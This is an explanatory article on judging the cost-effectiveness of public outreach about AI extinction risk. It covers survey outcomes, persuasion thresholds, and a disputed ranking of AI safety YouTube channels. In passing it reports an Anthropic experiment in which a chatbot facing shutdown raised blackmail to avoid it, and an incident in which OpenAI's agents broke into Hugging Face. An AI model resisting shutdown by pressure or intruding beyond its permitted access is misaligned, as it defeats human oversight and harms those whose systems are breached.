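# Measuring the cost-effectiveness of public communication about existential risk from AI

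## What outreach about AI extinction risk is and how its value for money is judged

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced AI systems cause human extinction, or leave people permanently unable to decide their own future. The worry centres on superintelligence, a still hypothetical form of AI that would outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The likelihood of such an outcome is sharply disputed. Most experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the species, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (April 2026). Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote in October 2025 that the technology's own developers give it a significant chance of causing extinction, as quoted in Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development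 of AI 'superintelligence'*. Studying the cost of persuasion does not settle this dispute, because changing a person's mind costs the same whether the new belief is true or false.

In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Wilson defines AI outreach as informing and engaging the general public about the risks of AI to grow the AI safety movement (the loose network of researchers, nonprofits and donors who try to prevent AI catastrophes). From here on, "outreach" has the slightly narrower meaning of public communication intended to change what people believe or do about existential risk from AI.

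Much outreach about AI extinction risk is video. A nonprofit may pay an established creator to cover the subject for their existing audience. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, sponsored an episode of the science channel SciShow that drew 1.8 million views, while all the videos on ControlAI's own channel in 2025 and 2026 had drawn just over 8,000 when The Philadelphia Inquirer reported the comparison. Other groups hire someone to make videos. *Guess Who Doesn't Think Human Extinction is Sci Fi?* introduces the first video Woodhouse made as an employee of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies. There are also books, of which the best known is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and films such as *The AI Doc*, whose trailer has had 5.8 million views on YouTube. Open letters ask readers for a signature. The Future of Life Institute, an American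 nonprofit, published one in October 2025 that called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. It had over 50,000 signatories, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. Events range from street protests to a one-day assembly in Washington for which the Future of Life Institute claims more than 650 leaders and advocates. Outreach also includes chatbots that answer visitors' questions about the risk.

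It is not always clear whether a campaign counts as outreach about extinction risk. ControlAI's website, *Superintelligent AI*, opens with the claim that AI "poses an extinction risk on par with nuclear war" and asks visitors to take action towards a ban. The Future of Life Institute's advertising campaign of February 2026 is less direct. Its script, released by Hardin (2026) in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, praises the hands that built America and the pride of a day's work, and does not mention extinction. A viewer may come to want AI regulation because of her job or her children without changing her mind about existential risk. Whether she counts as persuaded depends on the outcome the evaluator has chosen.

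### From closed doors to mass audiences

For years, the people most worried about extinction from AI mostly avoided talking to the public about it. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, from spring 2026, describes how they made their case to researchers, executives and the policymakers they could reach, partly because they feared that publicity would set off a race to build the technology. The fear had some basis, since Nick Bostrom's bestselling 2014 book *Superintelligence* was, on Transformer's account, part of the motivation for founding OpenAI. Donors were similarly cautious, and over a decade they put hundreds of millions of dollars into nonprofits and grants that addressed elite institutions. Some appeals were aimed at a wider audience. In 2023, more than 30,000 people signed the Future of Life Institute's call for laboratories to pause training their most advanced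 systems for at least six months, according to TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*.

The balance shifted toward public outreach in 2025 and 2026. Key (2025) describes a movement going from an expert "inside game" of lobbying and corporate research to public campaigns, protests and civil disobedience. Yudkowsky and Soares, who had long treated mass persuasion as a distraction, published their book. Soares toured with it and spoke at a protest in San Francisco in March 2026 that drew a couple of hundred people at most. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the nonprofit Palisade Research, concluded that the field had plenty of research on how AI systems might escape control but too few people able to explain it. Between January and March 2026, the Frame Fellowship trained eleven content creators, including former climate activists and a former TikTok book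 reviewer.

Nonprofits and philanthropists supply much of the money for this outreach. The Future of Life Institute buys advertisements and funds creators, and ControlAI sponsors episodes. According to Abramovitch's *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave grants to the animation channel Rational Animations, and the Long-Term Future Fund gave grants to Robert Miles, one of the earliest YouTubers on the subject. A few channels also earn money from advertising and sponsors, and some creators have lived on savings.

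Some people in the field are wary of the change. The commentator Anton Leicht told Transformer that a popular movement might drop extinction in favour of causes that draw crowds, such as bans on data centres, and might waste the experts' credibility. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replies that Congress will legislate on AI regardless, and that the groups that organise will shape the law. The dispute is partly about value for money, because if Leicht is right, a campaign can persuade many people cheaply and still leave its funders further from their goals.

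### The chain from money to policy

When outreach works, it does so through a series of steps. Money buys exposure, meaning that people see or hear the message. Some of them pay attention, and some of those who do change their minds. Part of that change lasts. A few of the people who stay persuaded act, and their actions may affect policy.

Suppose that a nonprofit spends 10,000 dollars on a video. All the figures in the table are invented.

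| Link | Result | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 10,000 dollars | Accounts, including unpaid working time |
| Exposure | 200,000 views | The platform's counter, corrected for repeat viewing |
| Attention | 80,000 views longer than one minute | Watch-time records |
| Changed belief | 400 additional people persuaded | A survey of viewers and of comparable people who did not see the video |
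| Lasting belief | 100 of them three months later | A second survey of both groups |
| Action | 5 additional letters to legislators | Counts of letters from both groups |
| Policy | Unknown | Evidence on how legislators decided |

The number of additional people persuaded is how many more people hold the chosen view than would have held it without the outreach. If the video won over 600 people and drove away 200, it persuaded 400 additional people, so the 10,000 dollars spent comes to 25 dollars each. This cost can't be worked out from the view count, because the same 200,000 views could have persuaded 40 people (250 dollars each) or 4,000 (2.50 dollars each). Outcomes further along the chain cost more, at 100 dollars for each person still persuaded after three months and 2,000 dollars for each letter.

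In accounts of real campaigns, it is easy to mistake one link in the chain for another. Hardin announced that the Future of Life Institute "could spend up to $8 million", but Combs (2026), in *Protect what's human*, reported an 8-million-dollar advertising blitz, treating the maximum as the cost. Cardinal & Pine's *NC ad campaign calls for AI regulations to protect what's human* (2026) gave a figure of 1.2 million dollars for North Carolina alone, which is closer to what an evaluator needs but doesn't show who watched. The Frame Fellowship's organisers, in *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, count more than 260 pieces of content, which measure output, and an estimated 7 million views, which measure exposure, in eight weeks. The fellows had to devote only 60% of their work to AI's effects on society, a category that includes workplace automation, so an unknown share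 of the views went to material that never mentioned extinction.

People can believe that AI threatens humanity and still vote on other issues. In autumn 2026, Zvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* quoted polling from the analyst David Shor in which 64% of American voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, but AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues in importance to them. Organisations have begun trying to turn belief into action. 80,000 Hours (2026), a nonprofit that gives career advice, offers readers who feel powerless about AI a list of projects that "millions can help with". Counting the readers who take up such a project would measure action, which a survey of their opinions could not do.

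### The basic concepts

The counterfactual is what would have happened without the outreach. Nobody can observe it directly, and comparing opinion before and after a campaign is a poor substitute. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face and an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a warning about extinction, the importance that voters attached to AI rose as much in one week as in the whole previous year, by Shor's measure. If a nonprofit had released a video that week and surveyed its viewers before and after, it would have recorded a large rise, most of which would have happened without the video.

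Random assignment lets researchers estimate the counterfactual. For example, a computer could randomly assign each of 20,000 volunteers, with equal odds, to watch either a video about AI or one of the same length about gardening. Because chance alone decides, the two groups will be similar in age, politics and earlier worry about AI, as well as in traits nobody recorded. News also reaches both groups equally. Letting people choose their video would make the comparison misleading, because those who choose a film about extinction are probably worried already.

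Afterwards, 42% of the first group and 40% of the second agree that AI could cause human extinction. The treatment effect is the difference, two percentage points. The 42% alone would overstate the video's effect, since 40% agreed without seeing it. Chance alone could easily produce a two-point gap between groups of 100 people, but would rarely do so between groups of 10,000.

If the same effect held for 200,000 separate viewers at home, the video would persuade 4,000 people. The example in the table assumes a tenth of that, or 400, because people who come across a video may watch less of it, and less carefully, than volunteers who agreed to sit through it, and because some of the 200,000 views will be repeat views by the same person. The size of this reduction is an empirical question, and the final price depends heavily on it.

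Average cost is total spending divided by total results, here 25 dollars. Marginal cost is the cost of one more result. Suppose the nonprofit spends another 10,000 dollars promoting the video to people who did not seek it out, and persuades 100 more. The average cost over both rounds is 40 dollars per person, but the second round cost 100 dollars per person, which is the relevant figure for a donor deciding whether to fund a third. Abramovitch uses averages to rank YouTube channels but concedes that funding decisions should be based on marginal cost.

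CPM is the price of one thousand advertisement impressions (the M stands for *mille*, Latin for thousand). Abramovitch estimates that a 30-second Super Bowl advertisement costs 8 million dollars and reaches 120 million viewers, a CPM of about 67 dollars. He estimates that promoting a video on YouTube costs about 3 cents for a view of some 15 seconds, or 30 dollars per thousand views. The Super Bowl's CPM is about twice as high, but each viewer gets twice as many seconds, so a dollar buys roughly eight minutes of viewing on either. CPM doesn't measure attention, so the impressions counted may include people who looked away.

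### Why funders want a number, and why they might distrust it

A donor with 100,000 dollars can pay for advertisements, an animated film or a creator's salary for a year, and without a common unit for comparing them, the donor has to choose by reputation and taste. A common unit also shows when to stop funding something, because donors should move their money once the next person persuaded by a video costs more than the next person persuaded by something else. Donors also ask for this kind of evidence. Abramovitch complains that charities in global health and animal welfare run randomised trials and check whether their results are counterfactual, while AI safety funders publish almost nothing of the kind. His model is GiveWell, a charity evaluator that puts its spreadsheets online so that readers can change the assumptions. People within the field want such evidence too. Akshyae Singh, a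 co-founder of the Frame Fellowship, says they tend not to do things without "absolute concrete proof" that they will work.

The main concern is that evaluations will favour what is easy to count over what matters. Abramovitch acknowledges that he began with communications, and YouTube in particular, because the figures there were the easiest to get. Creators whose funding depends on views also have a strong incentive to pursue them. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel Species, told an audience of creators about his video on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot facing shutdown raised blackmail as a way to prevent it. The video did poorly at first. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. This greatly improved its cost per view, but view counts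 don't measure whether the new title left viewers better informed, more worried or merely entertained. A dramatic title may also put off the sceptics whom a campaign most needs to reach.

The number of people reached hardly reflects some results of outreach. Representative Greg Casar came to take extinction risk seriously through Yudkowsky and Soares's book, according to Zvi. One member of Congress may matter more to policy than many thousands of viewers. Several people told Abramovitch that they work in AI safety at least partly because of Robert Miles's videos, so he gave Miles's audience a much higher weight than most others. This weighting includes Miles's influence on careers in the estimate, but its size is a matter of judgement. Another creator in the ranking objected that people think of Miles first mainly because he was there first.

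## Deciding what counts as a person persuaded

In the hypothetical example, the video persuaded 400 people that AI could cause human extinction. If the nonprofit had instead asked viewers how much they worry about AI, or whether they want its development paused, it would have counted different people as persuaded and calculated a different cost per person. An evaluator therefore has to choose which outcome to measure before calculating the cost.

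### Seven candidate outcomes

Unprompted awareness is the share of people who name AI on their own when asked what could cause human extinction. For *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) asked 1,452 British adults to write down three things "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity in the next 100 years". They estimate that 9% of the public would name AI, against 58% for climate change. When YouGov gave Britons a list of threats in 2023 and let them pick up to three, about 17% picked AI. Elsey and Moss suggest that some people find the idea plausible only after someone else raises it, and that others think of it but fear looking silly.

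The open question can't lead respondents, so it is hard to inflate the result through wording. It misses anyone who would put AI fourth, and it counts a person who thinks the risk is tiny but can't think of a third answer. Viewers of an advertisement that puts "AI" and "extinction" in one sentence could remember the pairing for an hour without changing what they believe, so the survey should come well after they see it. The result also depends on how answers are coded. Elsey and Moss count "robots" as AI but put general references to technology in a separate category, while Otto, who runs a similar survey for the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, also counts "computers". An evaluator who makes such choices after reading the answers can raise the figure.

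Agreement with a statement is cheaper to measure. In June 2023 Rethink Priorities (2023), the research organisation where Elsey and Moss work, showed Americans the Center for AI Safety's declaration that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics, nuclear war and other risks on that scale. It estimated that 59% of adults agreed and 26% disagreed. A follow-up, Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, asked a new sample for their reasons. Among those who disagreed, 36% said that other problems mattered more, and only 23% denied that AI would cause extinction. Someone who moves from disagreeing to agreeing may therefore have lowered the priority she gives to climate change without changing her view of AI. Agreement is also easy to inflate, because many people agree with whatever statement a survey shows them.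 If the campaign's video contains the statement, viewers may agree with it out of politeness, giving the answer they think the researcher wants, which is known as a demand effect.

Asking for a probability gives finer detail. The June 2023 survey also asked for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The mean answer was 26% and the median 15%, but the most common answer was about 1%, and 13% of people answered exactly zero. Rethink Priorities cautions that respondents may not grasp what their numbers imply. Answers also depend heavily on the time limit. From an April 2023 survey, Rethink Priorities (2023) estimated that 9% of Americans thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within fifty. A campaign could raise its score by leaving out the date, or by quoting an expert's probability in the video, since some viewers will repeat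 the figure they have just heard.

Worry is about feeling more than belief. The April survey asked how much people worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects on themselves and society, and 72% worried little or not at all. In June the figure was 68%, and 59% of that same sample agreed with the extinction statement. The worry question misses someone who calmly believes that AI may kill everyone, and it counts a father who is anxious about his son's chatbot. YouGov's usual question mentions extinction but asks how "concerned" people are, and Rethink Priorities points out that a respondent could take this to mean how likely the outcome is, how bad it would be, or how anxious it makes her. Small changes in wording may also matter. In 2023 YouGov found 46% concerned that AI will end the human race, while a separate YouGov survey that asked about "a technology" found 41%, even though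 anyone concerned about AI ought to be concerned about some technology. The surveys were taken on different dates, so wording may not explain the whole gap. Of the seven outcomes, worry is probably the one that ominous music would raise most, and the one that would fade soonest.

Salience is how much an issue matters to a person compared with other issues. A common way to measure it is to ask voters for their top issues. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll by the magazine The Argument that let 3,008 registered voters choose up to two. Salience is hard to inflate this way because AI can enter a voter's top two only by displacing another issue, such as the cost of living. A campaign could still inflate the result by giving respondents a short list of issues that includes AI. The measure also doesn't show what about AI bothers a voter, and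 it doesn't detect a rise from twentieth place to third.

Support for a policy is closer to what legislators decide, but it depends heavily on how the question describes the policy. In April 2023, 51% of Americans supported a pause on some AI research in Rethink Priorities' survey, compared with 58 to 61% in YouGov's. One version of YouGov's question mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter calling for the pause, while Rethink Priorities wrote "some" leaders and added that others disagreed, to reduce demand effects. Support also doesn't reveal respondents' motives. The easiest way to inflate measured support is to choose a policy that requires no sacrifice from respondents.

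Stated willingness to act is the hardest of the seven to find in published surveys. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, wanted to know which messages would make Americans more likely to sign a petition or contact their representative. They showed 1,063 people four messages at a time and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. This method ranks messages against one another, and could produce the same ranking even if none of them moved anyone to act. To count the people willing to act, an evaluator needs to ask a direct question, such as "Will you write to your representative about AI in the next month?" Saying yes takes less effort than writing, so the answers will overstate how many people act. Even among ControlAI's email subscribers, only about 2% act on a typical request.

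### The spread in 2026

Concern about AI is higher now than in 2023, but answers still vary greatly depending on the question. The table combines Jain's figures with two national polls from September 2026: a Politico survey of 2,064 adults, reported in The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Outcome | What respondents said | Share | Source |
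|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Require independent safety standards, even if AI slows down | 86% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Worry | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Probability | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% | The Blaze |
| Policy | Pause AI development | 48% | The Blaze |
| Policy | Stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated | 30% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
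| Probability | Human extinction because of AI is likely | 27% | Jain |
| Salience | AI is one of my top two issues | 6% | Jain |

Some of the spread comes from timing. The Argument finished its poll in early June, before the summer's security incidents, while Politico and Quinnipiac polled during or after September's wave of warnings. Comparisons within a single poll avoid this problem, and Jain's is the most useful. In that poll, 27% of voters called extinction likely, but 25% did so without ranking AI among their top two issues. About 2% did both, and about 4% ranked AI in their top two without calling extinction likely. The voters who hold the belief are therefore largely different from those who prioritize AI, and a campaign could raise either belief or salience without raising the other. For example, if it persuaded the 25% to rank AI in their top two, salience would rise but belief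 would not.

The September polls also show that support depends heavily on which policy people are asked about. Among the same Quinnipiac respondents, 86% supported safety standards for AI but only 30% supported halting it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. A campaign that measured its success by support for safety standards could win over at most the remaining 14%, however good its message.

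Even the 73% who are concerned about human survival may not have a rogue superintelligence in mind. In the same poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents. In Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), conducted in March, 80% were concerned about AI in general and 38% were "very" concerned, the same share as chose "very" for the survival question in September. This may be a coincidence, or many respondents may have used both questions to express the same general unease.

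### Thresholds, and people who move the other way

Several of these outcomes are measured on a scale, so the evaluator has to choose a cutoff to count people. In the Politico poll, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Depending on the cutoff, 17%, 37% or 63% of Americans count as holding the view.

The measured effect of a campaign also depends on the threshold for counting someone as persuaded. Suppose a video raises everyone's estimate of the probability of extinction by five percentage points, and the evaluator sets the threshold at 50%. Only people who started at 45% or above but below 50% would be newly counted as persuaded. That could be nearly everyone if almost all of the audience started in that range, or nobody if they all started at 1%. In 2023, half of Americans put the probability at 15% or less, so probably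 few were just below 50%.

Suppose ten people state a probability from 0 to 100. The table shows the answers they would give if they never saw the video and if they did.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the video | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 30 | 45 | 45 | 60 | 80 | 29 |
| With the video | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 45 | 55 | 60 | 40 | 85 | 34 |

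The mean rises by five points. With the line at 50, G and H cross upwards and I crosses downwards, perhaps because the video seemed alarmist. Gross persuasion counts everyone who crossed upwards, here two people. Net persuasion subtracts those who crossed downwards, which leaves one. If showing the video to all ten people cost 20 dollars, the cost per person persuaded is 10 dollars gross and 20 dollars net. With the line at 20, D and E cross upwards and nobody crosses downwards, so the net cost is 10 dollars per person. With the line at 75, the video persuaded no one, so the cost per person is undefined.

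A randomised experiment can measure only the net figure, because each person either sees the video or doesn't. If 30% of viewers and 20% of non-viewers are above the line, the video could have produced one convert and no defectors for every ten viewers, or two converts and one defector. Interviewing the same people before and after shows who switched, but not why.

Comparing groups chosen in advance can reveal some of the losses. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that since 2023 concern has risen from 42% to 61% among liberals but has barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. A campaign may not have caused this difference, but a national average would have hidden it. A campaign that persuades liberals and irritates conservatives could show a net gain and still lose the votes it needs in a divided legislature.

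### The dispute over which belief to aim for

If a viewer comes to want AI regulation only to protect her job, ControlAI does not count that as a success. But the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public on AI, sees such viewers as the start of a movement.

*Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* (Miotti, Amadori and Alfour) sets out ControlAI's plan for an international ban on developing artificial superintelligence (ASI). Governments would have to give up economic and military advantages for the ban, and spend money and goodwill on bringing in reluctant countries, so officials would face constant pressure to settle for less. Miotti and colleagues argue that people who vaguely dislike AI would let officials settle, and that only people who think their survival depends on the ban would hold out for it. They therefore regard general hostility to AI as insufficient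 and sometimes harmful. Their warning example is environmentalism, which gathered support from anyone with warm feelings about nature and ended up opposing nuclear power, a source of low-carbon energy. ControlAI once campaigned against deepfakes, but since the end of 2024 it has worked only on extinction risk, and it now counts staff time spent on job loss as a failure.

ControlAI also argues that only awareness is missing, because most people have never heard the danger explained plainly and find it intuitive once they have. The evidence for this is mostly ControlAI's experience of briefing lawmakers, and lawmakers who spend an hour on the subject are not typical of the public. Jain's poll counts against the argument, since a quarter of voters already call extinction likely and yet rank other issues higher. ControlAI could reply that ticking "likely" in a survey shows much less understanding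 than it has in mind. It expects the average person to need at least seven to ten viewings of each key message just to remember it.

Trippenbach and colleagues, from the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations, argue that when the public doesn't care much about an issue, lobbyists and officials decide it, which at present favours the AI industry. They think extinction is a poor way to make people care, because people avoid reminders of death and have no personal experience of an AI takeover. By contrast, in the foundation's survey of five countries in June 2025, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Laws prompted by such concerns could also help against catastrophic risks. For instance, a scandal over chatbots and teenage suicide might lead to compulsory safety testing before release, independent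 audits and legal liability. Extinction came last in their own message test, which is consistent with their view that it is a poor way to make people care, although the test measured only how compelling people found each message.

In November 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues saw no strong evidence that concern about existential risk was growing, but YouGov's figures for liberals now suggest otherwise. Economic fears have grown too, though. Saad (2026) reports in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that 27% of American workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, seven points more than a year earlier. Trippenbach and colleagues also concede that the route from everyday harms to serious regulation may stall at shallow measures such as age limits on chatbots, which is very close to what ControlAI predicts.

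Both sides cite the environmental movement. Trippenbach and colleagues see it as evidence that separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy can grow into a lasting policy agenda, while ControlAI sees it as evidence that people pursuing such an agenda lose sight of its purpose. They disagree about whether people who first worry about AI because of jobs or children will go on to demand protection against extinction, or will stop campaigning once they have a law on those issues.

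To test this, researchers could randomly assign people to a message about extinction, a message about jobs and children, or an unrelated video. Some months later, they would ask how AI ranks among people's concerns and whether they would support a ban on superintelligence with a stated economic cost. They would also ask whether a modest law, such as age limits on chatbots, would be enough. If the jobs-and-children group ranked AI higher but was content with the modest law, ControlAI's fear would be justified. If it ranked AI higher and supported the costly ban about as often as the extinction group, Seismic's approach would look better. The experiment couldn't show how legislatures behave, so researchers would also need to track how many child-safety and employment laws contain testing or audit rules broad enough to cover catastrophic risks, and whether the laws' supporters later back stricter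 ones. Until someone does this work, funders have to rely on judgement, and shouldn't treat one campaign's price per believer in extinction risk as comparable to another's price per supporter of regulation.

### Fixing the outcome in advance

An evaluator who sees the results before choosing a question and a threshold can nearly always find ones that make the campaign look good. Writing down both choices before spending any money prevents this.

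1. State what the campaign is supposed to change and how that would help. A funder who wants a ban on superintelligence and one who wants general AI regulation need different outcomes.
2. Choose one main outcome. Measure others if the budget allows, but label them as secondary, so that nobody can promote the best result afterwards.
3. Write out the full question with its answer options and time limit. Borrowing a published question makes it possible to compare the audience with the country. Avoid phrases from the campaign's own material, and put any open question before the first mention of AI.
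4. Set the threshold and the rules for coding written answers. Commit to publishing the whole distribution too, so that readers can try other lines.
5. Decide who counts and when, for instance adults in one state, three months after exposure.
6. Try the question on a few hundred people who haven't seen the campaign. If nearly all of them already hold the view, choose a harder question. Ask some of them to explain their answers, to find out whether they are thinking of extinction or of their jobs.
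7. Publish the plan with a date on it, including the result that would count as failure.

For the hypothetical video, the plan might count a person as persuaded if, three months after the video's release, she puts the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 10% or more. The result would be the treatment effect on the share of people who meet this threshold.

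## Counting the costs and the attention they buy

Once the outcome is fixed, the evaluator of the hypothetical video can look at what the video cost and how much attention it got, neither of which requires a survey. In September 2025, Abramovitch and Austin Chen used such figures to rank AI safety channels by the attention each dollar bought. Both work with Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects, including videos about AI safety. Within a day, creators began correcting the numbers, and one correction changed a figure by a factor of ten.

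### What belongs in the cost

Invoices for studios, cameras and editors are easy to add up, but they may cover less than half the cost. 80,000 Hours told Abramovitch that the first long video on its AI in Context channel cost 50,750 dollars in direct spending and about 75,200 dollars in staff time, so an evaluator who counted only the invoices would have captured about 40% of the total.

Staff time is also hard to price. In December 2025, 80,000 Hours reported a total cost of about 160,000 dollars for the same video, not 126,000. Direct spending was still about 50,000, so the difference comes from valuing roughly 450 hours of work at about 244 dollars an hour instead of about 167. 80,000 Hours says only that it made some assumptions. An hour of work costs an employer more than the wage, because the employer also pays for management, office space and the weeks between projects, and organisations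 differ in how much of this overhead they include in a video's cost.

Paid promotion belongs in the total too. Free promotion is harder to account for. 80,000 Hours announced its video in a newsletter with 500,000 recipients at no extra cost, but a group without such a list would have had to pay for that attention.

Unpaid work caused the sharpest dispute over costs. Michaël Trazzi, who posts short clips about AI on TikTok, put his costs at 8,000 dollars, for four weeks on a grant of 2,000 dollars a week. Abramovitch had used 24,000 and thought 26,000 would be fairer, since Trazzi had been posting for 13 weeks. Abramovitch argued that people don't work unpaid forever, and that leaving out unpaid work would let a creator improve his score by not paying himself. Trazzi later accepted the higher figure. That figure is also more useful to a funder, who would have to pay for all 13 weeks to get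 the same work again.

Even when unpaid time is priced at market rates, the estimates are subjective. Abramovitch generally asked creators what their time was worth. Drew Spartz of Species valued a year of his at $100,000, while the ranking uses $250,000 for a year of the host's time at the interview show Cognitive Revolution. Some of the difference between two channels' scores may therefore come from how their creators value their own time. Asking creators is still better than relying on public grant records, which led Abramovitch to underestimate Rational Animations' spending by about a fifth.

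### Whether to subtract revenue

Abramovitch subtracts advertising and sponsorship income from a channel's costs, because donors don't have to supply that money. This makes little difference to a channel that earns little. But the score is attention divided by net cost, so it grows without limit as a channel approaches breaking even. A profitable channel gets a negative score, which would rank it below every channel that loses money.

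Cognitive Revolution came close to this point. Its host agreed that it had spent about 500,000 dollars over a couple of years, half on production and half on his salary, and its revenue was also about 500,000 dollars. On those figures, the net cost is zero. Abramovitch instead valued the host's time at 250,000 dollars for each of two years, which raised the total cost to 750,000 dollars and the net cost to 250,000. The denominator therefore depends on a judgement about one salary. At 200,000 dollars a year, the score would be two-thirds higher. If Abramovitch hadn't subtracted revenue, the score would be a third as high. He acknowledged that the show "somewhat breaks my formulas" and said he was open to other numbers.

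Gross cost is the better denominator for judging how efficiently a channel turns work and equipment into attention. A donor instead needs to know what a donation would add. If a profitable channel would make the same videos anyway, the donation buys only what the channel does with the extra money, which could be nothing. An evaluator who reports costs and revenue separately lets readers do either calculation.

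### How the ranking works

Abramovitch wrote a script that collected the views and length of every video on a channel from YouTube. YouTube doesn't publish how long people watch, so he assumed that the average viewer sees 33% of a video, a figure based on conversations with creators. Where creators sent him their private watch-time records, he used those instead. He then multiplied the viewer-minutes by three weights to get quality-adjusted viewer-minutes (QAVM):

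QAVM = views × video length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment

The audience weight is 1 for a person picked at random from the world's population and higher for people with more influence, money or talent. Abramovitch expects most audiences to score between 1 and 10, but suggests that an audience of only the American president might deserve a weight of a billion. Fidelity is how much a minute of the video is worth compared with a minute of an average Robert Miles video, counting both the importance of the message and how well it comes across. If five minutes of a video are worth one minute of an average Miles video, its fidelity is 0.2. Alignment runs from −1 to 1 and measures how far the rater agrees with the message. Someone who most wants viewers to take up careers in AI safety, and considers a call to pause AI half as valuable, would give that call a 0.5.

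Abramovitch found that good channels produced about 150 to 300 QAVM per dollar. After weighting, Species and Cognitive Revolution ranked highest, along with well-produced videos of 5 to 30 minutes. Rational Animations ranked eighth with or without the weights because it had spent more than all the others combined.

Michael Dickens, a commenter, recalculated the ranking by unweighted views per dollar. The right-hand column, calculated from his published averages, compares each channel's viewer-minutes per dollar with the mean for all ten channels. Both columns use the original, uncorrected data.

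| Channel | Views per dollar | Viewer-minutes per dollar (mean = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| AI in Context | 36 | 2.5 |
| Species | 35 | 2.4 |
| Cognitive Revolution | 23 | 1.7 |
| Future of Life Institute podcast | 35 | 1.2 |
| The AI Risk Network | 8 | 1.0 |
| The Inside View (Trazzi's YouTube channel) | 7 | 0.4 |
| Robert Miles | 7 | 0.2 |
| Rational Animations | 5 | 0.2 |
| Doom Debates | 1 | 0.1 |
| Trazzi's TikTok account | 217 | 0.1 |

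Trazzi's TikTok account is far ahead on views but close to last on minutes, so the choice of unit matters more than anything else in the table.

For comparison, a dollar of YouTube promotion or Super Bowl advertising buys about 8 viewer-minutes, and Abramovitch calculated that paying people the world's average wage to watch would buy 10. None of these figures includes the cost of making the video. He weighted the Super Bowl audience by 3 because it is mostly American, which gives 24 QAVM per dollar. In the comments, he suggested that income would justify a weight of 7 for the average American, which would raise the figure to over 50. He also didn't adjust the advertisement for fidelity, although he gave every channel except Miles's a fidelity score of about 0.5 or less. A score of 0.5 would cut the 24 to 12. Good channels still yield more QAVM per dollar than the advertisement, by a factor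 of anywhere from 3 to 25.

### Robert Miles's channel, step by step

The published inputs are complete enough to work through Abramovitch's estimate for Miles:

1. If everyone had watched every video to the end, the channel would have had about 96 million viewer-minutes. At 33% watched, that becomes 31.6 million.
2. Public records showed about 300,000 dollars in grants over three years. Abramovitch took this as 100,000 dollars a year and multiplied by the ten years Miles had been making videos, for a cost of 1 million dollars.
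3. Dividing gives 31.6 viewer-minutes per dollar.
4. The audience weight is 12. Fidelity is 1 by definition, since Miles's videos are the reference, and alignment is also 1.
5. The result is about 379 QAVM per dollar.

Miles then reported that his channel's actual watch time was 46.4 million minutes, nearly 50% more than the estimate. He added an estimated 97.3 million minutes from his appearances on Computerphile, a popular computer science channel, and thought his total funding had been only about $300,000. By his estimate, the ranking had understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12.5 to 14.8, which would put his true score at around 5,000.

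Most of that increase is doubtful. Chen replied that the million dollars was meant to include income Miles had given up while funding himself, and another commenter noted that Miles had spent part of his grants on other projects. Adding the Computerphile minutes to Miles's total without Computerphile's costs also makes his work look cheaper than it was, because somebody else filmed those videos and built the audience. The correction to his own channel's watch time doesn't have this problem, and with that change alone the score is about 557.

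### How far the inputs can move a score

Trazzi reported the largest correction, writing that his TikTok account should have scored 389 QAVM per dollar rather than 18. He later described the 18 as plain viewer-minutes, before any weighting, and the arithmetic supports this. With Abramovitch's overall weight of 0.1 for the account, a score of 389 on 8,000 dollars would have required 31 million minutes of viewing, far more than Trazzi ever claimed. The table separates the three disputed points, and its first two viewing totals are calculated from the scores.

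| Inputs | Cost in dollars | Viewer-minutes | Per dollar, unweighted or at Trazzi's weight (1.0) | Per dollar at Abramovitch's weight (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ranking | 24,000 | 0.43 million | 18 | 1.8 |
| Trazzi's first correction | 8,000 | 3.1 million | 389 | 39 |
| Trazzi's later viewing total, with the higher cost | 26,000 | 4.15 million | 160 | 16 |

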